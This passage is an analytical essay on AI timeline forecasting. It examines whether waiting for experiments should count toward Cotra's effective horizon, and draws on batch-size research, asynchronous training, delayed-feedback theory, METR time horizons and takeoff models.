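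*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains how the benefit of a larger batch depends on gradient noise. Each data point gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise. In a small batch the noise dominates, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. Once the average points in roughly the right direction, doubling the batch doubles the compute per update for almost no gain. The change happens near the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of a single data point's estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

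McCandlish and colleagues found that training runs fit a simple trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of data points N:

(S/S_min − 1) × (N/N_min − 1) = 1

Reaching a given performance takes at least S_min updates, even with unlimited data, and at least N_min data points, even with unlimited time. The critical batch size is N_min/S_min. A run at this batch size takes 2S_min updates and 2N_min data points.

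Suppose that S_min is 100 and each update waits for a 24-hour experiment.

| Batch size | Serial updates | Calendar time | Data points, relative to N_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1,100 | 3 years | 1.1 |
| Critical | 200 | 200 days | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 110 | 110 days | 11 |

Since each data point takes the same compute, the last column also shows relative compute use. Waiting doesn't add to compute use directly, but a developer in a hurry may choose a larger batch to wait less. Going from 200 days to 110 this way would take 5.5 times as much compute.

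Across eight tasks, the critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small model that compresses pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million observations for five-a-side Dota 2. Each Dota observation is a moment of play, not a whole game. The Dota figure is a lower bound because McCandlish and colleagues couldn't afford the full set of runs.

They expected sparse rewards and long horizons to raise the noise scale, partly because of the credit assignment problem. This would help keep calendar time down, because a developer can collect the extra attempts in parallel. Cotra told Filan that she separates this kind of noise from horizon length. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its answers needs more images, but it can process them all at once. When a long sequence of actions earns a single reward at the end, the actions have to happen one after another, and only rewards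 along the way can shorten the wait for feedback.

Later research has focused on language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size of the OLMo models starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, with a similar pattern at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A run that started with small batches and enlarged them reached a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* notes that the usual scaling laws for pretraining leave out calendar time, which depends heavily on batch size. Other experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data, and much less with the size of the model. If this also held for reinforcement learning, S would grow more slowly than the amount of data. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *brain inspired agi and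 the lifetime anchor* noted that training on very large batches can finish in relatively few serial steps, though this doesn't guarantee that it finishes quickly.

None of this directly shows how small S could be for a research agent, and all of it assumes that the developer can run a whole batch at once. If a batch contains 100,000 episodes and each needs a GPU for 24 hours, running them together takes 100,000 GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, each batch takes ten days, and 1,000 updates take 27 years. The limit is then the number of GPUs, and the cost is the experiment compute, E. S × D is the limit when hardware is plentiful or when the wait uses no hardware, as with a person's approval.

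### Running the model faster

The delay also includes the time the model spends working, which is only five minutes per cycle for the research agent but may be most of the delay for an agent that thinks throughout a long episode. That is why Cotra expected long-horizon training to run the model far faster than human speed.

Her theorem example uses a speed of one subjective year per hour. At that speed, 1,000 serial updates would take 42 days with a horizon of about one year, the median of her long band. With a horizon of 32 years, the top of the band, they would take 3.7 years, and that wait may be part of why she had doubts about the longest horizons.

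That speed would be hard to reach. At 3 tokens per subjective second, a subjective year is about 95 million tokens, so the model would have to process about 26,000 tokens per second in a single sequence. At the running example's 100 tokens per second, a subjective year takes 11 days, and 1,000 updates take 30 years.

A faster model doesn't shorten delays outside the model. If the research agent processed 26,000 tokens per second, its cycle would shrink from 24 hours and five minutes to 24 hours and about one second. Human feedback is another such delay. At four words per second, a person needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel, possibly longer than the model took to write it.

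### Learning from older versions of the model

A developer can keep updating the model while experiments run. In asynchronous training, copies of the model keep launching experiments, and each update uses whatever results have arrived. If the running example's trainer made one update per hour, 1,000 updates would take about 43 days instead of 2.7 years. But each result would come from a version of the model that is 24 updates old. This problem, called staleness, means the model learns from decisions it might no longer make.

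The technique is older than language models. *GAC* (2026) traces it to A3C, which showed that loosening the synchronization between generating data and updating the model can greatly speed up training, and to IMPALA, which added a correction for data generated by older versions of the model. Language-model developers have revived it because generating and scoring attempts often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning.

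One correction is importance sampling, which weights each old attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the model that wrote it. But the weight for a whole attempt is a product over all its tokens, and the research agent writes about 15,000 tokens per experiment. In the extreme case where the current model is 0.1% more likely to write each of them, the weight is about 3 million, and that attempt outweighs all the others.

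The usual remedy is to cap each weight separately, but according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), this leaves a bias even with many attempts at each problem. The paper proposes a different cap and proves that training converges, with a bound that depends on the random delays. The new cap outperformed the alternatives on reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3 models, both with fixed delays and in a simulation where longer responses were staler. Research agents would show the same pattern, since the slowest experiments return results from the oldest models.

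Staleness also limits how much the model can change per update. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports experiments in which the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the copy that generates the data. If the same rule applied to the running example, results that are 24 updates old would require a learning rate about 24 times smaller. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, 24 small updates would then achieve about as much as one large one, and asynchronous training would save no time.

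This calculation is pessimistic, because many synchronous runs probably use a learning rate well below the limit and could tolerate some staleness without penalty. But a developer can't easily tell from a short test whether a run is stable. The unstable runs collapsed when the number of updates times the learning rate reached a roughly constant value, so a lower learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse.

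Newer methods try to treat stale data more selectively. Trainers commonly limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and apply the same limit to every token. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the limit for the tokens whose probabilities have drifted most since the model wrote them, and leaves the limit for other tokens unchanged. This improved results when staleness was high.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model generates an attempt from the staleness that builds up while the finished attempt sits in a queue. Its method shortens the queue by filtering out surplus attempts. Training with this method reached its best performance in 2 hours and 54 minutes, sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training. This kind of filtering would probably help the research agent little, because most of the staleness would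 build up during the 24-hour run, before the attempt reached the queue.

### Using stored results

A developer can avoid the delay altogether by training on feedback that already exists, for example by having the model imitate an expert's records. Predicting the results of new experiments from stored ones also removes most of the waiting, though the developer still needs some real runs to correct the predictions.

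If the research agent's trainers alternated between one round of real experiments and 100 updates based on predicted results, 1,000 updates would need only ten rounds. Those rounds would take about ten days with 24-hour experiments and 300 days with 30-day experiments. The predictions would have to stay accurate through each set of 100 updates, even as the agent moved away from the kinds of experiments in the archive. If the trainers had to run real experiments more often to keep the predictions accurate, the total time would move back toward S × D.

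### The theory of delayed feedback

Asynchronous training lets a model keep acting before its feedback arrives, which can make it learn less well. Theorists measure this effect by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with making the best choice every time. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds to the regret in stochastic problems, where each choice has a fixed distribution of results, but multiplies it in adversarial problems, where the results may change over time in any way.

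For the stochastic case, they proved that

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum over all choices of Δ × M

Δ is how much worse a choice is than the best one on average, and M is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for that choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two training recipes, one of which scores a point lower. It launches one run per hour and each run takes 24 hours, so at most 24 results are outstanding. The delay adds at most 24 points to the bound on the total loss, whether the agent launches 100 runs or 10,000.

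In the proof, the learner keeps a queue of results for each choice and runs an ordinary algorithm designed for immediate feedback. When the algorithm needs a result for a choice, the learner takes one from that choice's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner repeats the choice until a result arrives. Results for the same choice are interchangeable, so the algorithm behaves as it would without the delay.

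This doesn't work in the adversarial case, where it matters when a result was produced. The learner instead runs several copies of the algorithm, each of which waits for its own feedback before acting again. With 24 results outstanding, there are 25 copies, and each learns from a twenty-fifth of the data. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the regret bound becomes five times as large.

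The additive result requires a finite set of choices, results that are independent of each other and of the learner's choices, and delays that don't depend on the results. Joulani and colleagues believed the contrast between the two cases was right, but they had no matching lower bounds to prove it, except when the learner sees the reward for every option. A training run's score doesn't depend on the date, so the stochastic case seems to describe single experiments better. It fits less well when the reward is the improvement over the best known result, because that result changes as research advances. An agent's failed runs may also end sooner than its successful ones, which would violate the assumption about delays.

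For repeated choices among a fixed set of options, the best known stochastic bound in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) has a delay term that grows with the number of missing observations but not with how long learning lasts. In the adversarial case, the delay term is the square root of the total delay, so it keeps growing as learning continues.

Research agents take many steps before they get a reward, so episodic reinforcement learning is a closer comparison. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, studied episodes whose losses can change adversarially. With full information about the losses, regret grows as the square root of the sum of the number of episodes and the total delay. If every result arrives 24 episodes late, the total delay is 24 times the number of episodes,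 and regret is again about five times as large as with no delay. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) simply has the learner postpone processing each episode until its losses arrive, and the delays again add a term to the regret.

Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) studied the stochastic version in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that delay adds a term to the regret that is proportional to the average delay, counted in episodes, and doesn't depend on the total number of episodes. The extra regret also grew linearly with the delay in their simulations, which used average delays of up to 500 episodes in a small environment where the learner had to keep moving right along a chain of up to 30 states.

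One of their two methods also bears on S. The learner keeps the same policy until it has seen enough new data, for example until the number of observed visits to some combination of step, state and action has doubled. With h steps per episode, s states, a actions and n episodes, it then makes at most

h × s × a × log₂(n/(s × a) + 1)

updates. For a chain of five states with two actions and five steps, this is about 830 updates for a million episodes and 1,160 for 100 million. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 40%. In return, the main part of the regret bound roughly doubles.

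These numbers don't apply to a language model, which has far too many possible states for the bound to be informative. The learner in the theory also keeps a table of everything it has observed and recomputes its policy from that table, so an old result is as useful as a new one. A language model learns through small changes to its parameters, and the collapse experiments suggest that stale results can limit the size of every change. The additive penalty therefore probably understates how much delay would hinder a developer who trains a research agent asynchronously.

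## How far do training-cost estimates move when the measure changes?

For the research agent with the 24-hour run, counting calendar time instead of tokens makes the training-cost estimate 8.6 times as high. At the recent growth rate of developers' compute, that moves the forecast by about 11 months. Longer experiments widen the gap. With a 30-day run, the estimate is about 260 times as high, and the forecast moves by a little over two years.

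### Three lengths of run

Training compute is proportional to H in Cotra's formula, so one number converts any horizon into training compute. Her medium band has a median training compute of 3e34 FLOP and a median horizon of 8.8 subjective hours, or about 32,000 subjective seconds, which gives about 1e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon. The medians of her short and long bands give 3e29 and 3e30, so the conversion is only accurate to within a factor of about three.

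In the table, the agent uses 30,000 tokens per experiment, and only the length of the run changes. The last column gives the combined compute of the experiment and the agent, assuming one GPU running at 1e15 FLOP per second and a model with Cotra's F of 1e16.

| Length of run | Cost if H is calendar time | Cost if H is the token horizon | Cost with experiment compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3e32 FLOP (short band) | 1e34 FLOP (medium band) | 1e34 FLOP (medium band) |
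| 24 hours | 8.6e34 FLOP (medium band) | 1e34 FLOP (medium band) | 1.9e34 FLOP (medium band) |
| 30 days | 2.6e36 FLOP (long band) | 1e34 FLOP (medium band) | 2.7e35 FLOP (medium band) |

For the five-minute run, calendar time gives a training-cost estimate 33 times too low. For the 30-day run, its estimate is 260 times the one from the token horizon. Part of that difference reflects real computation, since a GPU ran for a month, but adding the experiment's compute to the token-based estimate still gives only a tenth of the calendar-time estimate. If the experiment used ten GPUs, the two estimates would roughly agree, but only by coincidence.

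A forecaster who assigns a task to a band and uses the band's median training compute gets different errors. The 24-hour run has no error, because both horizons fall in the medium band. For the 30-day run, calendar time moves the task into the long band and raises the estimate from 3e34 to 1e38 FLOP, a factor of about 3,300 instead of 260. The five-minute run drops into the short band, and its estimate falls by a factor of 3,000 instead of 33. The bands are fine for spreading weight over an uncertain horizon but too coarse for a horizon that a forecaster can calculate.

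For a smaller model, the choice between tokens and calendar time matters much less than whether the forecaster includes the compute for experiments. The present-day model with 1e11 parameters uses 6e11 FLOP per subjective second and, with the constants from Cotra's video-game example, needs about 1.1e12 data points. If each data point is a research cycle with a 24-hour run, the agent's own processing comes to about 6e27 FLOP, or 5.5e28 FLOP counting calendar time. The experiments would take another 9e31 FLOP, which neither figure includes.

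### When research is a small part of training

Nobody could train a model this way. At Cotra's F, 1e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon implies about 1e14 data points, and 1e14 runs of 24 hours would take one GPU about 270 billion years. Even the smaller model would need about 3 billion GPU-years. Most of the training data would have to be something that takes far less GPU time to produce, such as text.

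The next table mixes full research cycles with data points that take one subjective second each, and leaves out experiment compute. The figures in brackets show each cost relative to the token-horizon cost in the same row.

| Share of data points that are research cycles | Token horizon | Calendar time, 24-hour run | Calendar time, 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1e34 FLOP | 8.6e34 (8.6 times) | 2.6e36 (260 times) |
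| 1% | 1e32 FLOP | 8.7e32 (8.6 times) | 2.6e34 (260 times) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2e30 FLOP | 9.6e30 (4.8 times) | 2.6e32 (130 times) |
| 1 in a million | 1e30 FLOP | 1.1e30 (1.1 times) | 3.6e30 (3.6 times) |

If 1% of the data points are research cycles, every training-compute estimate falls about a hundredfold, and so does the difference in FLOP between the measures. The ratio between the measures hardly changes, because those cycles still account for nearly all of the compute. For this agent, the ratio shrinks only once the short data points make up a substantial share of the compute, at around one cycle in 10,000 data points. With a 30-day run, counting the wait still more than triples the estimate at one cycle in a million data points.

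If compute grows by a steady factor each year, the error in a forecast date depends on the ratio of estimated to true training compute. An estimate that is ten times too high makes the date too late by the same number of years whether the true figure is 1e32 or 1e34 FLOP.

### From FLOP to years

At the 1e17 FLOP per dollar that Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, a run of 1e34 FLOP would have cost $100 quadrillion, about a thousand times the world's annual output. The calendar figure of 8.6e34 would have cost nearly nine times that. Neither run was possible in 2020, so the difference matters only for how long developers must wait to afford one.

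That wait depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of computation a developer can buy, multiplied by how much further better algorithms make it go. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, an error of a factor r in the training cost moves the date by

ln(r) / ln(g)

years. Astral Codex Ten gives g as 10.7, from Epoch's data. About 3.6 of this is growth in the compute itself, and the remaining factor of 3.0 comes from algorithms. Since ln(8.6) is about 2.16 and ln(10.7) is about 2.37, an 8.6-fold error costs 0.9 years.

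Cotra expected slower growth. Astral Codex Ten puts her expectation at 3.6-fold a year, but her inputs for the period after 2025 imply that effective compute grows at most about 2.6-fold a year. That figure assumes that compute prices halve every two and a half years, spending doubles every two years, and algorithms halve the compute requirement every two years, the fastest rate she assumed for any of her six estimates.

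Forecasts made without Cotra's assumptions imply even slower growth. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs Cotra's model on predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, answered each of the relevant questions. Their median answers imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, spending doubles every 8.4 years and better algorithms halve the computation required every 1.6 years. Together these give about twofold growth a year.

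| Yearly growth in effective compute | 5-minute run: calendar date too early by | 24-hour run: calendar date too late by | 30-day run: calendar date too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (Epoch's data, from Astral Codex Ten) | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's expectation, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.6-fold (Cotra's inputs after 2025) | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
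| 2.0-fold (tournament superforecasters) | 5.1 years | 3.1 years | 8.1 years |

So the same mistake about waiting time shifts the estimate by more than twice as many years under Cotra's own assumptions as under recent growth rates. The shift would be larger still once spending reached her cap of 1% of GDP, because spending would then grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. At that point, with her price assumptions and her fastest algorithmic progress, the 30-day error would shift the estimate by about 8.5 years.

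The top row assumes that recent growth continues. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute and investment could feasibly continue until 2030. The most credible reasons for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy. Spending has more than doubled every two years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. But these totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they don't show how quickly the cost of a single training run is rising.

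The years in the table apply to one estimate of the training cost, not to Cotra's whole forecast. Her genome estimate also uses H, with a horizon of one to 32 subjective years, so the estimates that depend on H carry 75% of her total weight. Her lifetime and evolution estimates don't use it, so the combined median would move by less than the table suggests even if a forecaster made the same mistake in every estimate that includes H.

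### How this compares with the forecast's other errors

By 2026, Astral Codex Ten considered Cotra's median of 2050 about twenty years too late. Its review of what went wrong relies on John Crox's comparison of Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 with the growth rates in Cotra's forecast and in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of compute, but left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year. The actual factor was about three.

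Cotra based her figure mainly on work by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

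An error in a growth rate compounds, while the choice between tokens and calendar time changes the estimate by a single factor. The error in algorithmic progress grows by a factor of 2.3 each year (3 divided by 1.3). It passes 8.6 after about two and a half years and 260 after about six and a half, so by early 2027 Cotra's assumption about algorithms will have put her further off than counting a 30-day wait as thinking. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2043 to 2030.

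The tournament's forecasts also shift the estimate, but in the opposite direction. Hadshar found that with the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gave a 20% chance that developers could afford the training run by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's own inputs. The implied median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending made the largest difference. Hadshar adds that these differences matter little if training takes far less compute than Cotra expects, because developers could then afford the run soon under almost any growth rate.

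Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice among Cotra's horizon bands hardly matters, because her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel and keeping only the medium band barely changes the result. This is true for her weights but need not hold for others. Hadshar notes that Cotra's model is very sensitive to the distribution of required compute, which the weights on the three bands strongly affect. Astral Codex Ten's other argument is that the bands make little difference in a forecast that has to cross twelve orders of magnitude, but the medians of the short and long bands are seven orders apart. That argument is much more convincing for the choice between tokens and calendar time, which differ by less than one order of magnitude for the 24-hour run and about 2.4 for the 30-day run.

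The review's other argument about horizons is weaker. It concludes that a horizon of seconds is no longer plausible for AGI, because METR has found that AI systems can complete tasks that take people hours. It considers a horizon of years unlikely, because people can usually split long projects into shorter pieces. But METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas H measures how much a model processes for each piece of feedback in training. A model trained mostly to predict the next word may learn to do a four-hour task. If anything, its success would be evidence that short training horizons can be enough for long tasks.

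Cotra's estimates of the required compute span a far wider range than any of these errors. She ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP, roughly what it took to train AlphaStar, and considered values up to 1e27 unlikely, reasoning that companies would already have paid for a transformative model if it were that cheap. The review puts the top of the range at 1e45 FLOP, which gives a spread of 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra's median for that estimate, which is based on evolution, is 1e41 FLOP, and using it reduces the spread to 18 orders of magnitude. In either case, even the 260-fold error for the 30-day run covers less than a seventh of the range, measured in orders of magnitude.

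A single uncertain constant can also matter more than the measure of time. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 has an 800-fold effect, three times as large as the effect of counting a 30-day wait. The growth rates should have a wide range too. The review quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for compute prices and algorithms as fixed numbers.

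### The FLOP figures are historical

Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer would have needed about 4e31 FLOP in 2025 instead of 1e34. Researchers measured that gain on language models, and it may be smaller for a research agent.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 1e26 FLOP in training. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the remaining gap of about 400,000-fold in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2030. With calendar time as the horizon, the date would be early 2029 for the five-minute run, mid-2031 for the 24-hour run and late 2032 for the 30-day run.

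These dates show how large the shifts are and aren't a forecast, because they assume that every data point is a full research cycle and leave out the compute for the experiments. If only 1% of the data points were research cycles, the token-horizon date would be about two years earlier, in mid-2028. Counting calendar time for the 24-hour run would still add 11 months.

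## Where does waiting time enter other AI timeline models?

Epoch AI and METR each have their own horizon measure, and neither counts the same thing as Cotra's effective horizon, H. Newer models also treat experiments as an input to AI research. Waiting can therefore enter these models in a way it can't enter Cotra's formula, because slow experiments can delay progress without making the final training run larger.

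### Tokens until a judge can tell

Epoch AI's Direct Approach measures how many tokens a judge must read, on average, to be confident whether a model or a human wrote them. As the model improves, each token gives the judge less evidence, so the count rises. Scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to its training compute, then give the compute needed to reach any chosen count.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and must reach odds of nine to one. The log odds have to rise by ln(9), or about 2.2. If each token adds 0.01 on average, the judge needs about 220 tokens. If the model improves until each token adds only 0.001, the judge needs about 2,200.

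A model that can pass for a human over text as long as a research paper can presumably write one. But a paper about a 30-day training run needn't be longer than a paper about a five-minute run, so neither the waiting time nor the compute used by the experiment affects the length required.

### Hours of human work

METR's measure starts from people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of more than a hundred software tasks, has an AI agent attempt them, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the curve is equivalent to

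chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, b is how sharply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person h hours.

h measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it, so METR rejects the common reading of h as the time an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR doesn't publish their exact running times, which vary greatly with the provider and the setup. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes h as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could work on them at the same time.

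Whether the human time includes waiting for a training run depends on the task. In *Quality Assurance*, METR tells people who test new tasks to pause the timer while a long-running program, such as a training run, blocks their progress. Kwa and colleagues used estimates instead of formal timed attempts for 21 of their tasks. They based some of these estimates on how long such testers took, and those probably leave out waiting.

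Each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours, the human experts' time limit, which included any waiting. For the other timed tasks, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean time of successful attempts by paid experts, and in describing the timing they don't mention pausing the clock for long-running programs.

In the running example, the agent's 30,000 tokens equal about 2.8 hours of human reading and thinking. A person doing the same work would log 2.8 hours if the timer paused during waits and 26.8 hours, or 9.6 times as long, if it kept running. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, models would reach a 26.8-hour horizon about 22 months after a 2.8-hour one. At the 143-day doubling time they found for 2024 models, the gap is about 15 months.

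Few of METR's tasks can contain a wait that long. METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for task designers, recommends tasks that need little computing power and run on one virtual machine. It lists training a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch as impractical and suggests adapting a pretrained one to consumer hardware instead.

Even a small inconsistency could matter if it mostly affects long tasks, as waiting probably does. A researcher writing for METR thinks errors in human times would barely change the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But he reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

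Pausing the timer seems closer to what METR wants to measure. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, said task length should capture something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this idea hard to pin down. Waiting for a run takes almost no actions, so by this measure it would add little to a task's length.

### From Cotra's horizon to METR's

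Kwa and colleagues cite Cotra's effective horizon as an earlier concept similar to their time horizon, but forecasters use the two differently. The clearest example is *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The forecasters still estimate how much effective compute advanced AI requires, but they think benchmark trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. They extrapolate METR's time horizon to the length at which they guess an agent could do all of a project's coding, and use this to set the compute requirement.

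The time horizon replaces Cotra's whole formula, not just H. Forecasters don't multiply it by FLOP per subjective second, and an agent with twice the time horizon doesn't necessarily need twice the training compute.

| Measure | What it counts | Does a 24-hour wait make it longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon | What the model processes per data point | No |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Tokens a judge needs to read | No |
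| METR's time horizon | Time a skilled person takes on a task | Not for RE-Bench, where every task counts as eight hours, or for METR's test runs, where the timer pauses; possibly for other timed tasks |

The forecast is more sensitive to the shape of the trend than to how METR times its tasks. According to the note for METR, changing the assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move the date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

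### Experiments as an input to research

Tom Davidson's takeoff model bases its training requirement on the brain, as Cotra's does, but also models how AI speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes a summary of it. Davidson splits software and hardware research into many tasks and forecasts how much more effective compute developers need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. How much research gets done depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments. Research makes software more efficient, which multiplies the developer's effective training compute.

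If experiments are slow or scarce, developers take longer to reach the required compute, but the requirement stays the same.

The AI Futures model makes a similar distinction within research. Automating coding lets a project run experiments faster, while better research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, makes each experiment more valuable. As coding improves, further gains matter less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. The forecasters revised how they model research automation, which moved their median for fully automated coding three to five years later than in their previous model, largely because they now expect less speed-up from partial automation. That is a bigger shift than the 15 to 22 months from the timer.

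Both models limit research by the amount of compute, which isn't the same as how long researchers wait for results. A developer with 24 times as many GPUs has 24 times the experiment compute, but a day-long run that can't be split across GPUs still takes a day.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the strictest view of experiments. In their model,

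rate of algorithmic progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of training compute. Here E is the rate at which a developer uses experiment compute, not the compute used by one experiment. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from more compute. The formula doesn't include researchers. Over time, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so if growth in compute halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too.

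Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They acknowledge that their assumption is contestable because it rules out AI labour speeding up research without more compute.

### Four hours of thinking and a day of waiting

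Suppose a research cycle consists of four hours of thinking, at human speed, and 24 hours of waiting for an experiment.

| Change | Thinking | Waiting | Cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 24 hours | 28 hours | 1 |
| Thinking 30 times faster | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 24.1 hours | 1.16 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1.17 |
| Runs 12 times shorter | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4.7 |
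| Thinking 30 times faster and runs 12 times shorter | 8 minutes | 2 hours | 2.1 hours | 13 |

The horizon H is four subjective hours in the first two rows, so including waiting time in H would make the training estimate seven times too high. Leaving waiting time out of a model of research speed would be a worse mistake, because the model would give a speed-up of 30 instead of 1.16.

The mistake could change a forecast a lot. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, at a rate that depends only on how many cycles researchers complete. At current growth rates, the 400,000-fold gap between the compute used in the largest training run of early 2025 and the estimated compute needed to train the research agent would close in five and a half years. If research went 1.16 times as fast, algorithms would improve 3.6-fold a year and the gap would close four or five months sooner. If research really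 went 30 times as fast, the gap would close in under five months. Neither speed-up estimate allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

In measurements by Peng and colleagues, agents improving a small model's performance on SWE-bench Verified spent 63–88% of the elapsed time waiting for training and grading. Even if they thought instantly, they would finish only 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast. The agents already think quickly, so this limit applies to any further acceleration. The waiting share may be an underestimate because it leaves out training that overlapped with other work.

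### More runs, smaller runs, better runs

A developer can run more experiments at once. Someone working nonstop could keep seven of these experiments going, since each needs four hours of thought in a 28-hour cycle. A model that thinks 30 times as fast could keep about 180 going and complete 30 times as many as the person in the same time. But it would need about 180 GPUs and would still get only one round of results a day.

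Parallel experiments also duplicate each other. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ, so when λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate. If λ were 0.5, 30 times the effort would make progress only 5.5 times as fast.

Smaller runs help more in the table, as long as their results also hold for large models. The AI Futures forecasters also think that projects with plenty of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments. Their model doesn't capture this shift, so they expect progress after full automation to be somewhat faster than it predicts.

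The remaining reply is to choose experiments better, so that fewer are needed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly. A model planned experiments on eight AI research tasks and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote all the code. Each attempt had one H100 for up to 40 hours and could run only one experiment at a time. The paper compared the GPU time each model needed to reach a given score with the time the best human expert on the task needed.

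The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much, for a multiplier of 2.3, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needs to run ten of the 24-hour experiments one after another, a researcher with that multiplier would need about 104 hours of GPU time instead of 240. If that researcher also thought 30 times as fast, the whole project would take about 105 hours instead of 280, so choosing experiments better saves far more time than thinking faster.

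The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores, regardless of compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

A model can also use waiting time to think productively. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with its GPU time, although the uncertainty range includes no improvement, and total cost rose by 53%. The model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping a run.

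These tasks were deliberately easy to check, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier roughly halved for both models they tested, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also note that a multiplier of two means the work takes half the time on the same GPU, not that it needs half as many GPUs.

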